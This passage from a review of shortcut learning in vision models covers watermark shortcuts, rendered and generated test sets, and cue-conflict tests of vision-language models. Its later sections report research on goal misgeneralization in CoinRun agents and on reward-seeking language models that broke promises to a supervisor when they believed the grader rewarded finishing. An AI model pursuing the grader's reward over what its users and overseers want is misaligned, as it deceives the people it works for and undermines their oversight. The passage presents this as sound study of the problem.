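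Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered picture. Another classifier estimates how a test picture differs from the ordinary ones and weights the layers accordingly. The method did best on pictures where both cues were misleading, but developers must know in advance which shortcuts to alter.

### Why removing one shortcut can expose another

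Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the effect with a simple classifier that adds up evidence from independent cues. After training on unlimited data, a cue that is right with probability ρ has a vote of size

*s* = ln(ρ ÷ (1 − ρ))

The classifier is correct if the votes for the right label outweigh the votes against it.

Suppose the car's body indicates the right label 90% of the time, so its vote is 2.2. The background and the object each indicate the right label 95% of the time, so each has a vote of 2.9. If only the background indicates the wrong label, the total is 2.2 + 2.9 − 2.9 = 2.2, and the classifier's answer is right. Now suppose developers retrain the classifier on pictures with random objects, which removes the object's vote. With the same wrong background, the total falls to 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7, and the answer is wrong.

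The background's vote is the same size as before, but the classifier does worse because the object no longer helps to outvote the background when it misleads. Alavi calls this loss of accidental support. If both cues mislead, removing the object's vote raises the total from −3.7 to −0.7, which is still wrong, but by less. In this model, removing a shortcut can harm some groups but never lowers accuracy on the worst one. If the body were right 99% of the time, its vote of 4.6 would outweigh either shortcut alone, so removing either one would be enough.

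The reweighting results fit this account, since accuracy rose when both cues were misleading. CutMix lowered that accuracy to 10%, but the theory does not cover CutMix because it makes neither cue random. Li and colleagues describe the wider gaps as greater reliance on the other shortcut, but in Alavi's account, a gap can widen even if the network gives that shortcut no more weight than before.

In simulations of the simple classifier, accuracy changed in the direction the theory predicted in 99.4% of 19,200 cases. Alavi also found the predicted pattern in deep networks trained on pictures with several planted shortcuts. But when the simulations altered half of the training examples, only 35% of the predicted losses occurred, because the classifier still gave the altered cues some weight.

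### A watermark that means "carton"

Li and colleagues also found an accidental shortcut in ImageNet. Many training photographs in the class "carton" (a cardboard box) have a Chinese watermark across the centre with the name of a carton factory or a contact person. None of the carton photographs in the validation set has one. To test for this shortcut, they made ImageNet-W, a copy of the validation set in which every photograph has a transparent watermark repeating the Chinese word for "shortcut".

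Adding the watermark lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. The watermark also covers part of the object, so this fall alone does not prove that the network had learned to associate watermarks with cartons. The average probability it gave to "carton" rose by less than 8 percentage points, which suggests that some of the errors had another cause. The results for cartons are better evidence of the association, because accuracy on them rose by 40 percentage points (20 of 50 photographs), even though covering a carton should make it harder to recognise.

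Across the models in the main comparison, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points, while accuracy on cartons rose by 26.7. Versions of CLIP gained 12 to 16 points on cartons. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, a huge collection of web images used to train some of these versions, so a larger training set had not removed the shortcut.

Reducing one shortcut had much smaller side effects on ImageNet than on UrbanCars, so the evidence for a trade-off between shortcuts is much stronger on UrbanCars. When Li and colleagues retrained ResNet-50's last layer with painted-style pictures, accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet improved, but the watermark's effect on cartons rose from 30 to 36 points, a difference of three photographs. Training with altered backgrounds produced the same increase. Training with watermarks cut the effect on cartons to 14 points and barely changed the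 measure of background use, which was a drop of 5.2 points before and 5.3 after.

### Background, size and position together

The effect of a background may also depend on how large the object is and where it stands. In most ImageNet photographs the object is near the centre, and on average it fills about half the picture. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, made a set called Hard-Spurious-ImageNet to vary these factors:

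1. Cut out the rectangle that contains the object.
2. Use one model to outline the object in the original photograph and another to fill the hole with plausible scenery.
3. Shrink the rectangle to one of three sizes.
4. Paste it in the centre or the top right corner, either on its own filled-in background or on one from a random class.

The table shows the accuracy of ConvNeXt-Base, a recent CNN that scores 86% on ordinary photographs.

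| Rectangle's share of the picture | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Random background, centre | Random background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80% | 77% | 67% | 61% |
| 14% | 74% | 70% | 51% | 46% |
| 6% | 60% | 50% | 20% | 15% |

For objects in the centre, a random background lowered the score by 12 points at the largest object size and 39 at the smallest. A test with only large objects would have made the background look much less important. Position had a smaller effect, at most 10 points.

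Fatima and colleagues made a second version with backgrounds from classes that a network could often identify from the background alone, such as bobsled and volleyball. The objects were nine breeds of dog and a box turtle. When the objects were at their smallest and in the corner, ConvNeXt-Base recognised 1% of them and ResNet-50 recognised none. Some of these errors may come from confusing similar breeds rather than from relying on the background.

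Other differences between the pictures may also affect the results. The rectangle includes some of the object's original surroundings, which blend into its own background but look out of place on a random one, so the visible rectangle might affect a network's prediction. Xiao and colleagues avoided most of this difference by giving every object a new background. The filled-in scenes may also contain other objects, or a second copy of the same object if no box marked it. Fatima and colleagues compared ImageNet's boxes with those drawn by a detection model and found an average overlap of 87%, with 139 classes below 80%. They conclude that few target objects remain in the backgrounds.

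ConvNeXt-Base's accuracy for the largest central objects on random backgrounds fell from 67% to 43% when the researchers pasted objects cut out along their outlines instead of rectangles. They attribute the drop to poor outlines of small, thin objects such as insects, but losing the original surroundings may also have contributed.

They did not test people on the finished pictures, so some of the smallest objects could be hard for anyone to recognise. After further training on equal numbers of all the combinations, a ResNet-50 scored 54% on the smallest corner objects with random backgrounds, up from 7%, which gives some indication of how many are recognisable. These objects therefore contain more usable information than the first scores suggest, although the network may also have learned to look for a pasted rectangle.

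### Rendered scenes

Rendering computer models of objects, as Cutler and colleagues did, avoids the edges left by pasting objects into images. Researchers can also add a realistic setting, then move the camera or change a surface while keeping everything else fixed. *PUG* (2023), from Meta, rendered its images this way with the game software Unreal Engine. Its ImageNet test has 88,328 pictures of 724 objects in 151 classes, and each series varies one factor. The table gives accuracy averaged over all values of each factor.

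| | ImageNet | Object turned | Object tipped | Size | Texture | Light | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82% | 38% | 24% | 36% | 27% | 14% | 30% |
| Swin | 84% | 57% | 35% | 53% | 40% | 19% | 42% |
| ViT, larger training set | 84% | 38% | 22% | 33% | 29% | 4% | 27% |
| CLIP, large | 73% | 52% | 29% | 51% | 41% | 4% | 33% |

Two models with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, Swin and the ViT, differed by up to 20 points on the renders. The differences between the ImageNet column and the others are harder to interpret because the table has no score for a standard render in which nothing varies. Without one, the effect of tipping an object can't be separated from the effect of rendering it. The documentation for *PUG* also says that some objects may be partly hidden and that the quality of the computer models of the objects varies significantly. The results are better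 suited to comparing networks on the same pictures than to estimating how often they would fail on photographs.

Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026), in *MAPS*, checked the quality of their 3D object models more carefully. They collected 2,618 models in 560 ImageNet classes and inspected each by eye. A search algorithm then varied the camera, lighting and background colour until a network recognised the object. A ViT recognised 2,605 of the objects. It also recognised five that all three networks in the check had failed to recognise, once the camera was allowed to move closer. This rules out the explanation that a network fails because an object is unrecognisable from every view. It does not show that the object is recognisable in every test picture, or to people.

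The main MAPS test varied nine factors: four for the camera, three for the light and two for the background's colour. Camera distance and height were the main causes of failure for all 20 networks tested. Recent CNNs and transformers had similar patterns of sensitivity, which differed from those of older networks. MAPS does not vary an object's material, and its backgrounds are plain colours, so it can't measure how the effect of material or a realistic setting compares with that of viewpoint.

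Part of the camera's effect is unavoidable, because a distant object covers few pixels and a view from above can hide its most distinctive parts. *Frozen Scenes, Shifting Winners* (2026) makes this point about software that scores rendered scenes. Moving the camera from above to eye level changed CLIP models' scores by 21% to 39%, but it also changed what a person could see. Only testing people on the same renders could show how much of the effect is particular to networks.

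*Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset* (Leinberger, 2026) also varied material, setting and fog in Unreal Engine. Accuracy was much lower on renders than on photographs, especially for ordinary supervised networks. DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 did better, but also failed on views from above.

### Pictures generated from a description

Diffusion models can produce settings and materials that would take a long time to build by hand. For *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) gave Stable Diffusion descriptions such as "a backpack in the wheat field" and "a backpack made of leather". They combined 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. A version of CLIP recognised 94% to 96% of these pictures, compared with 75% of ImageNet photographs.

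The published set is much harder because Zhang and colleagues kept only pictures that four networks had all misclassified. Three of the four were versions of CLIP, including the one that had scored so well, and the other was a ResNet-50. After people checked the pictures, 4,835 remained. Of the networks not used for the selection, ResNet-101 scored 13% on these pictures and another CLIP model scored 22%, while both scored 68% on ImageNet.

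These figures show that different networks fail on many of the same pictures. They do not show how often a network fails on generated pictures in general, because the selection removed most of the pictures that networks get right. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect by selecting ImageNet photographs in the same way:

| | All ImageNet photographs | Selected photographs | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
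| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68% | 11% | 22% |
| LLaVA | 79% | 41% | 50% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 89% | 65% | 72% |

The selected photographs were even harder than the generated pictures, so selection alone can produce a drop this large. LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, which answer in text, chose between the right label and CLIP's most confident wrong one, so LLaVA's 50% accuracy is no better than guessing.

Selecting the pictures that networks fail on also raises the share of pictures the generator got wrong. Suppose 10 of 1,000 pictures don't show the requested object, and the networks fail on all 10 and on 40 of the good pictures. The faulty pictures then make up 1% of the original set but 20% of the selected one.

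People must therefore check the pictures. Graduate students first removed bad ones. Online workers then saw a picture with the name of its intended object and said whether they could recognise that object and whether the thing shown could be used as one. Zhang and colleagues discarded the answers of workers who failed control questions, and the remaining 679 workers agreed on 91% of a sample. But confirming that a picture shows a plunger is easier than naming the object without help, so the check does not give a human score to compare with the networks' accuracy.

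Each description also produces a new picture, so the backpack in the wheat field is a different backpack from the one in another setting. The lighting and style change with the setting too. Further training on generated pictures gives a rough idea of how much their unfamiliar look matters. A ResNet-18 trained on additional easy generated pictures improved from 9% to 28% on ImageNet-D, but only from 22% to 26% on ObjectNet, a set of photographs with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints. Much of the gain on ImageNet-D may therefore come from adapting to the look of Stable Diffusion's pictures.

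Editing an existing picture keeps more of it fixed. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) changes the view from which an X-ray appears to have been taken, to test whether a diagnosis depends on it. According to the paper, such edits require strong assumptions that real data probably violate. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), a radiologist with over 35 years of experience rated 70 edited and 30 real mammograms without knowing which were which. The edits introduced some visible differences, but many of the real images also received middling realism ratings.

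A few faulty edits can do serious harm if developers use them for training. In Alavi's model, if one shortcut remains, the share of edits that can alter the object itself before the classifier fails on the worst group is

(*p* − *q*) ÷ (2*p* − 1)

where *p* is the reliability of the intended cue and *q* that of the shortcut. With *p* = 0.99 and *q* = 0.95, the limit is about 4%. If no shortcut remains, *q* becomes 0.5 and the limit rises to 50%.

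### Planning the test as an experiment

*PUG* varies one factor at a time in its ImageNet test, which would miss a result like Fatima and colleagues', where the background matters more when the object is small. Testing every combination soon becomes expensive. Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, proposes to borrow methods that statisticians developed for this problem:

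1. Choose a small, planned set of combinations and make pictures of them.
2. Measure the network's error on each picture and estimate how much it depends on each factor.
3. Sort the problems into gaps in coverage, where training lacked some values of a factor, and shortcuts, where an irrelevant factor affects the error.
4. Make training pictures that address these problems, then repeat the test.

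A full test of five factors at two levels each has 32 combinations, but Sarkar's plan uses only eight. It includes every combination of three factors, A, B and C, then makes D high whenever A and B agree and E high whenever A and C agree. Sarkar does not mention that this plan can't separate the effect of D from a joint effect of A and B. The reported experiments avoid this problem because they used large balanced sets of pictures instead of the eight-run plan.

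For each factor, the method calculates

*F* = variation in error between the factor's values ÷ variation in error within each value

A factor with no effect has an *F* of about 1.

Sarkar tried the method on dSprites, a set of simple white shapes. A small CNN learned from 30,000 pictures to tell squares, ellipses and hearts apart. The pictures had two deliberate faults: each shape always appeared in its own third of the picture (left, middle or right), and only 5 of the 40 orientations occurred. The network scored 49.9% on balanced pictures. *F* was 45.9 for orientation and 2.1 for horizontal position, and the method flagged both factors.

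The low figure for position shows a weakness of testing factors separately. A network that relied only on position would be right a third of the time at every position, so position would barely affect its average error. The shortcut appears in the combination of shape and position, which a one-factor *F* does not measure. Sarkar acknowledges that such cases may require testing several factors together.

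To correct the faults, Sarkar made 2,000 pictures with more orientations and 500 pairs that differed only in horizontal position. Training on them raised accuracy to 79.0%. The same number of pictures drawn at random from the full balanced set gave 82.4%, and another random scheme gave 85.1%. Sarkar treats both random schemes as ideal references, but anyone who controls a renderer can vary all its factors at random. The experiment therefore supports the method more for diagnosing faults than for choosing training pictures.

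Sarkar also added a penalty for any difference in the network's internal activity between the two pictures of a pair. Accuracy was lower with the penalty, at 75.1%. *F* for position fell to 1.0, but *F* for the shape's size rose from 5.8 to 26.3. A second experiment, in which a network labelled every pixel of a simple scene, had a larger side effect. *F* for background complexity fell from 89.8 to 9.8, while *F* for camera angle rose from 2.2 to 134.5 and *F* for light intensity rose from 10.3 to 97.6. Sarkar calls this sensitivity transfer and suggests that the network reuses the freed capacity for other irrelevant cues.

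The increases may partly come from how *F* is calculated, because a tiny difference between camera angles can produce a very large *F* when hardly any error remains. After training, the second network's labels had an average overlap of 0.998 with the correct ones. Sarkar also reports the later values of *F* only for networks trained with the penalty, so the new training pictures could have caused some of the change. The UrbanCars results are stronger evidence that fixing one shortcut can worsen another, since accuracy fell by as much as 18 points when reweighting used labels for only one cue.

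## From wrong features to wrong goals

Removing one shortcut can leave a network relying on another, because several rules may still fit the training data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many different models that score equally well on new data from the same source. The same problem can arise when developers train an AI agent to pursue a goal, because they judge it by a score and the agent may have learned a different goal that earns the same score. Image tests let researchers study a small, controlled version of this problem.

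### Many rules, one score

D'Amour and colleagues use an epidemic in its first weeks as one example. In a standard model, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, where β measures how fast infected people pass the disease on and *D* is how many days they stay infectious. Early case counts determine only this rate, which is 0.2 both when β = 0.3 and *D* = 10 and when β = 0.7 and *D* = 2. Both versions fit the early counts equally well, but at the peak about 30% of the population is infected in the first and under 5% in the second.

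They looked for the same problem in vision models by training 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in the random numbers used in training. They did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger CNN already trained on 300 million images, varying only its final training on ImageNet. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. ObjectNet is the set of photographs with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints.

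| | ImageNet | Pixelated | Changed contrast | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% (0.1) | 19.7% (2.4) | 9.1% (0.8) | 25.9% (0.2) |
| BiT | 86.2% (0.1) | 55.5% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but their accuracy varied much more on some altered images, and a copy's ImageNet accuracy hardly predicted its accuracy on those images. On average, two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 16% of ImageNet photographs and 51% of ObjectNet photographs.

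These results only partly support D'Amour and colleagues' description of the choice among equally good rules as arbitrary. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50's score by 56 points, far more than the difference between copies, so the copies shared most of the weakness. Tests with planted cues also show that networks often learn to rely on the same cue each time, usually the simpler one.

When the training data are underspecified, the intended rule scores as well as any other, so developers who find a way to select it need not give up any accuracy. In other cases, the shortcut improves the training score. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, and their judgement may be based on information that the photograph lacks. If it is, the most accurate rule for those photographs has to use the ink. Colour in Colored MNIST was also a shortcut of this kind,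 because it predicted the label better than the digit did.

### Learning both rules and asking which was meant

The company Aligned AI built a deliberately ambiguous image set called HappyFaces. Every picture shows a face with a word written across it. In the labelled pictures, all smiling faces have the word "HAPPY" and all unsmiling faces have "SAD", so the intended task could be either to recognise the expression or to read the word. A second set, without labels, also includes smiling faces marked "SAD" and unsmiling faces marked "HAPPY". An algorithm has to use both sets to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words. A person can then choose between them by labelling a single mismatched picture.

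The test set contains all four combinations of word and expression in equal numbers. An algorithm that used the word for both answers would score 100% on words and 50% on expressions, so only an average above 75% shows that it has separated the two cues. The task gets harder as mismatched pictures become rarer in the unlabelled set, and it is impossible if there are none. When they made up 10% of that set, Aligned AI's method scored 92.5%.

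Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, had introduced a method for problems of this kind, called DivDis:

1. Give one network two or more final layers, called heads, that share all the layers below them.
2. Train every head to label the training pictures correctly.
3. At the same time, make the heads' answers on unlabelled pictures as independent of each other as possible.
4. Find the unlabelled pictures on which the heads differ most, have a person label a few of them, and keep the head that gets the most right.

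The first three steps amount to minimising

error on the labels + λ₁ × dependence between the heads + λ₂ × imbalance in each head's answers

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights. The dependence term, known as mutual information, is zero when one head's answer gives no information about the other's. Simply rewarding disagreement could fail, because a head that always gave the opposite answer on unlabelled pictures would still be using the same cue. The last term stops a head from giving every unlabelled picture the same label.

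Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird in training. With two heads, DivDis scored 82.4% on the worst combination of bird and background, compared with 34.8% for a pair of networks trained independently. It needed only four labelled test pictures to beat two other methods that used 128. DivDis did worse on a set of celebrity portraits, scoring 55% on the worst group. The best earlier method scored 81% there when developers tuned it using labels for the misleading cue, but 41% when they tuned it without those labels.

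The method depends heavily on the unlabelled pictures. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that DivDis works best when the two cues are unrelated in those pictures, while D-BAT, a similar method that rewards disagreement, works best when the cues always conflict. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points when the pictures had a less favourable mix of cues, and by up to 20 when the methods used the second-best choice of network and pretraining. Using more than two rules brought no meaningful improvement. Someone still has to collect pictures in which the cues conflict, even if almost none of them need labels.

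### An agent that runs past the coin

In reinforcement learning, developers train an agent, a program that chooses actions, by giving it a numerical reward for good results. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, has to avoid monsters and other obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right end, usually ignoring the coin. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for a goal other than the one it was rewarded for.

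The experiment has the same design as an image test with a misleading background:

| | Cows and camels | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| Intended rule | Name the animal | Go to the coin |
| Shortcut | Name the background | Go to the right end |
| Training | Every cow stands on grass | Every coin is at the right end |
| Test | A cow stands on sand | The coin is somewhere else |

Another of their experiments resembles a cue-conflict test. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the yellow gem 89% of the time, so it mostly followed colour rather than shape.

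Exceptions in training help here too. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made CoinRun agents much more likely to go for the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them wherever they were placed.

The share of coins collected is a poor measure of what an agent has learned, because an agent running right will hit some coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) compared a trained agent in *CoinRun* with a simple program that cycled through three rightward moves. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and the program in 55.50%. The agent's behaviour was more informative. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

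Armstrong and colleagues, some of them from Aligned AI, then applied the idea behind HappyFaces. Their proprietary method used images from 50 new levels, without rewards, to produce two possible goals, reaching the coin or reaching the right end of the level. After a person chose between two pictures, the agent trained further on the chosen goal and got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued both goals, without a person choosing, got it in 65.42%. They did not include an agent trained with randomly placed coins, which would have shown how high a score is possible.

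In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) showed when rare exceptions are not enough to correct a wrong goal. Suppose the best possible average reward is 1, and the wrong goal reduces the agent's reward in only one training level in 1,000. An agent with the wrong goal then loses at most 0.001 on average. If training stops once the agent is within 0.01 of the best possible reward, the agent may still have the wrong goal.

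Their alternative uses regret:

regret = best possible reward in a level − reward the agent gets there

A second program searches for levels where regret is high, and the agent trains on those. If the agent ignores the coin, the search should find levels where ignoring it loses reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an ideal version of this training prevents goal misgeneralization. In their maze experiments, existing versions did better than ordinary training but still sometimes failed. The proof assumes that developers can create levels that expose the wrong goal and reward the agent correctly in them.

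### What the grader rewards and what users want

Language models may learn a goal that is harder to expose. During reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automatic program, scores the model's answers. As long as the grader rewards the right things, a model that does what its users or developers want behaves the same as one that does whatever the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) compare this with CoinRun and tell the two kinds of model apart by changing what a model believes.

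Researchers trained two copies of a version of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, on invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents stated the reverse. In a coding task, both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but they could finish only by breaking that promise.

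| Share of promises broken | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In this conflict test, the two cues are beliefs about what different parties want. The later model followed the grader much more closely. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend even for something as trivial as coding style, though it was weak or uncertain in some tests. The evidence comes from one training run, and they did not check broadly whether the invented documents had changed the models in other ways.

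Moving the coin in some training levels worked in CoinRun because an agent that ran to the right end in those levels lost reward. Varying the training tasks may not prevent reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts the grader's judgement gets a high reward in every training task. *Physics of RL*, which uses a simplified mathematical model of training, even proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

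### Where the comparison stops

A classifier that labels a cow as a camel has no goals or plans, but its mistakes are relevant to agents with goals because a wrong rule can get through training without any planning. Langosco and colleagues note that their CoinRun results do not demonstrate planning inside the agent either. They define a goal by behaviour, asking whether an agent's path is more probable for something pursuing a reward than for something following a fixed routine. In a small grid world, this test gave a probability of over 99% that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 7% for a path on which the agent got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

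The same behaviour can also fit several goals. The CoinRun agent might have learned to move right or to reach the wall where the coin used to be. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times. But the part of the system that predicts future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. Even in this simple game, two parts of one system had learned different stand-ins for the coin.

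Skill and goal are harder to separate in a classifier, because a network that mislabels a bird may still be able to recognise it, as the Waterbirds networks could once the background was removed. Even so, a classifier's error is one wrong label, whereas an agent can use its skills to pursue a wrong goal over many steps. Langosco and colleagues argue that this makes goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous than a loss of skill.

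Image tests also can't show whether a model would behave differently if it recognised that it was being tested. Some language models in Højmark and colleagues' study did recognise this. When the prompt stated what the grader and the users preferred, one model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. This is one reason the researchers put beliefs about these preferences into training documents instead.

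### Predictive features that people do not use

A model can also use different features from people without being wrong. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) studied the tiny changes to an image that can make a network mislabel it. They proposed that these changes alter real patterns that people can't see but that predict the label. Many researchers had previously treated the errors as flukes.

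They assign each image *x* a label *y* of +1 or −1, and treat a feature *f* as a number calculated from the image. Their two definitions are, in simplified form:

useful: the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is above zero

robust: the average stays above zero even after the most damaging small change to each image

For example, if a feature and the label are each +1 or −1 and match 90% of the time, their product averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If a tiny change can reverse the feature in every image, the worst-case average is −1, so the feature is useful but not robust.

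To test whether such features are enough to classify ordinary photographs, they randomly assigned a new class to each of a set of small photographs, such as "cat" for a dog. They changed the pixels slightly until a standard network classified the photograph as a cat, then labelled it "cat". The resulting training set looked mislabelled throughout to a person. A new network trained on it still did well on ordinary photographs with their correct labels, so the slight pixel changes must carry real information about the classes.

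Some misleading changes to an image use no predictive pattern. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have constructed such changes, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates these "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular network, from changes that use features of the data. The patterns are also not always meaningless to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people guessed, well above chance, which labels a machine had given to many of these images.

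The result of Ilyas and colleagues is a good reason not to assume that a feature is wrong just because humans don't use it. But their test photographs came from the same collection as the originals, so the result does not show whether the patterns would still predict the label under other conditions.

### Similar representations, different rules

Other research, including *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), tries to bring models' internal representations closer to people's. A common way to measure the match is to compare the images a network represents as similar with those people judge to be similar. A closely matched network organises images much as people do, but its final layer still determines which of that information it uses for a given task.

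Suppose a network describes each picture by two numbers, one for the animal (cow +1, camel −1) and one for the background (grass +1, sand −1). Suppose people also judge a cow on grass to be as similar to a cow on sand as to a camel on grass, as these numbers imply. One classifier's final layer could use only the animal number, and another's only the background number. Both classifiers would match people's similarity judgements perfectly, but the one using the animal number would have a shortcut gap of 0, while the one using the background number would have a gap of 100 points.

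## What the tests show about vision-language models

In an ordinary classifier, the final layer fixes which features decide the label. In a vision-language model (VLM), the user's question also affects which features decide the answer. Most VLMs have an image encoder, often a version of CLIP, that turns the picture into lists of numbers called tokens. A language model processes these tokens together with the question and generates the answer.

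Combining an image encoder with a language model makes errors harder to interpret. Rewording a question may change which cue the model follows. The language model may also give the usual answer to a question regardless of what the picture shows. Even when the model uses the picture, an error may come from the encoder, from how the language model processes the encoder's tokens, or from its subsequent reasoning.

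### Steering a model with words

In 2024, *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* tested vision-language models on the 2018 cue-conflict images, such as the cat with elephant skin. When the models chose among the 16 categories, their shape bias ranged from 53% to 74%. CLIP, the image encoder in many of them, scored about 60%. People had scored 96%.

The researchers then searched for questions that would raise or lower the shape bias. A second language model repeatedly rewrote the question, using the resulting shape bias as feedback. For one VLM, InternVL-Chat 1.1, shape bias ranged from 49% to 72% depending on the question, and the model named one of the two cues about as often as before. The range may be narrower on new images, because the search used the same images as the test. Instructions had a similar effect on people in the 2018 study. Their shape bias fell to about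 70% when they had to name the texture.

In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on seven other conflicts. Each image combined photographs of different objects, for example one on the left and one on the right, or the coarse forms of one with the fine detail of another. The researchers tuned the questions on 16 kinds of object and tested them on 16 others. The table covers four of the conflicts and four models that anyone can download. The second and third columns give the share of answers that named the first cue.

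| Conflict | People | Models, neutral question | Models asked for first cue: named it | Models asked for second cue: named it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 51% | 47–72% | 100% | 100% |
| Object or written word | 68% | 57–93% | 97–99% | 99–100% |
| Foreground or background | 60% | 52–55% | 55–76% | 54–68% |
| Coarse forms or fine detail | 80% | 42–60% | 57–68% | 48–67% |

Asking the models for the left object or the written word worked almost perfectly, while asking for the background or the fine detail worked much less well. To find out why, Gavrikov and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify each object from the models' internal activity. At the best layer, these classifiers were right 96% to 99% of the time for left and right and for object and word, but at most 72% of the time for coarse and fine detail. The language model hardly receives the fine detail, so a question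 can't select it.

Missing information is a weaker explanation for the foreground and background results, where the classifiers reached up to 86%. The researchers also added a few trained tokens to the encoders of two models and left everything else unchanged. These tokens raised the rate at which the models chose the targeted option, foreground or background, to between 97% and 99%.

Showing the models five solved examples instead of changing the question rarely helped. The models often recognised that the examples always named the written word, but still named the object.

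### Words and colours that disagree

A written word can interfere even when the question is about something else. In the Stroop test, a classic psychology experiment, people see a colour word in ink of another colour, such as "red" in blue, and name the ink colour. They are slower and make more mistakes than when the word and ink match. In October 2026, Teker, Xiao and colleagues gave models a version of this test in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*. Ten words in ten inks made 90 conflicting images and 10 matching ones.

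CLIP and SigLIP-2 choose the caption that best matches a picture rather than writing answers. On the conflicting images, they chose the caption with the right word 98% and 100% of the time, but the caption with the right ink colour only about 20% and 6% of the time. When scrambled letters replaced the word, CLIP's choice matched the ink colour 78% of the time. CLIP could therefore recognise the ink colour, but a readable colour word interfered.

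Teker and colleagues also asked VLMs that write answers, "What color is the word in this image?" On images where the written colour and the ink colour conflicted, Kosmos-2 never named the ink colour, and LLaVA named only the ink colour 54% of the time. The researchers made the question ambiguous on purpose, so answering with the written colour is not clearly a mistake.

The results for Qwen2-VL are better evidence because the model was asked explicitly about the ink. When told to ignore the written word, it was right on 31% of the conflicting images. With a shorter question that did not mention ignoring the word, it was right on 60%, and with nine other wordings its scores ranged from 24% to 97%. A low score with one wording is therefore weak evidence that a model can't see the ink.

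All the VLMs that wrote answers in this test date from 2024 or earlier. In the object-or-word test by Gavrikov and colleagues, text distracted larger models less. The smallest Qwen3.5 model named the object in 29% of its answers to a neutral question, and the largest in 97%.

### Crossing lines and shapes made of scenery

Some early tests used pictures so simple that knowledge of the world could hardly help. In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) asked models whether two circles overlap, how often two lines cross and which letter of a word is circled. They also had the models count overlapping shapes, nested squares, the rows and columns of a grid, and the paths between two stations on a simple subway map.

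Four leading models averaged 58% accuracy, compared with 24% for guessing. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 78%. Most models did much better when the shapes or letters were farther apart, so the difficulty was in seeing fine spatial detail rather than in understanding the questions.

In two small open models, a simple classifier using only the encoder's output could tell with at least 99% accuracy whether the circles touched and how often the lines crossed. The encoders had therefore captured the information needed for these two tasks, and the failure came later, when the language model had to turn it into an answer. The researchers could not examine the four leading models this way.

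Some newer models have nearly solved this test. Qwen reports scores of about 97% for three of its Qwen3.5 models, compared with 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 80% for its earlier Qwen3-VL-235B and 76% for GPT-5-mini. The images have been public since 2024, so some of the improvement may come from training on similar pictures.

Shapes are harder to recognize when they have no outline of their own. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Hemmat, Davies and colleagues present IllusionBench, a 2024 test made of pictures in which ordinary parts of a scene together form an object, such as a village laid out in the shape of an animal. They made the pictures using a diffusion model with an add-on that makes it follow a black-and-white shape as well as a written description. The test's three sets of pictures show everyday objects, company logos and icons, each in 11 kinds of scene.

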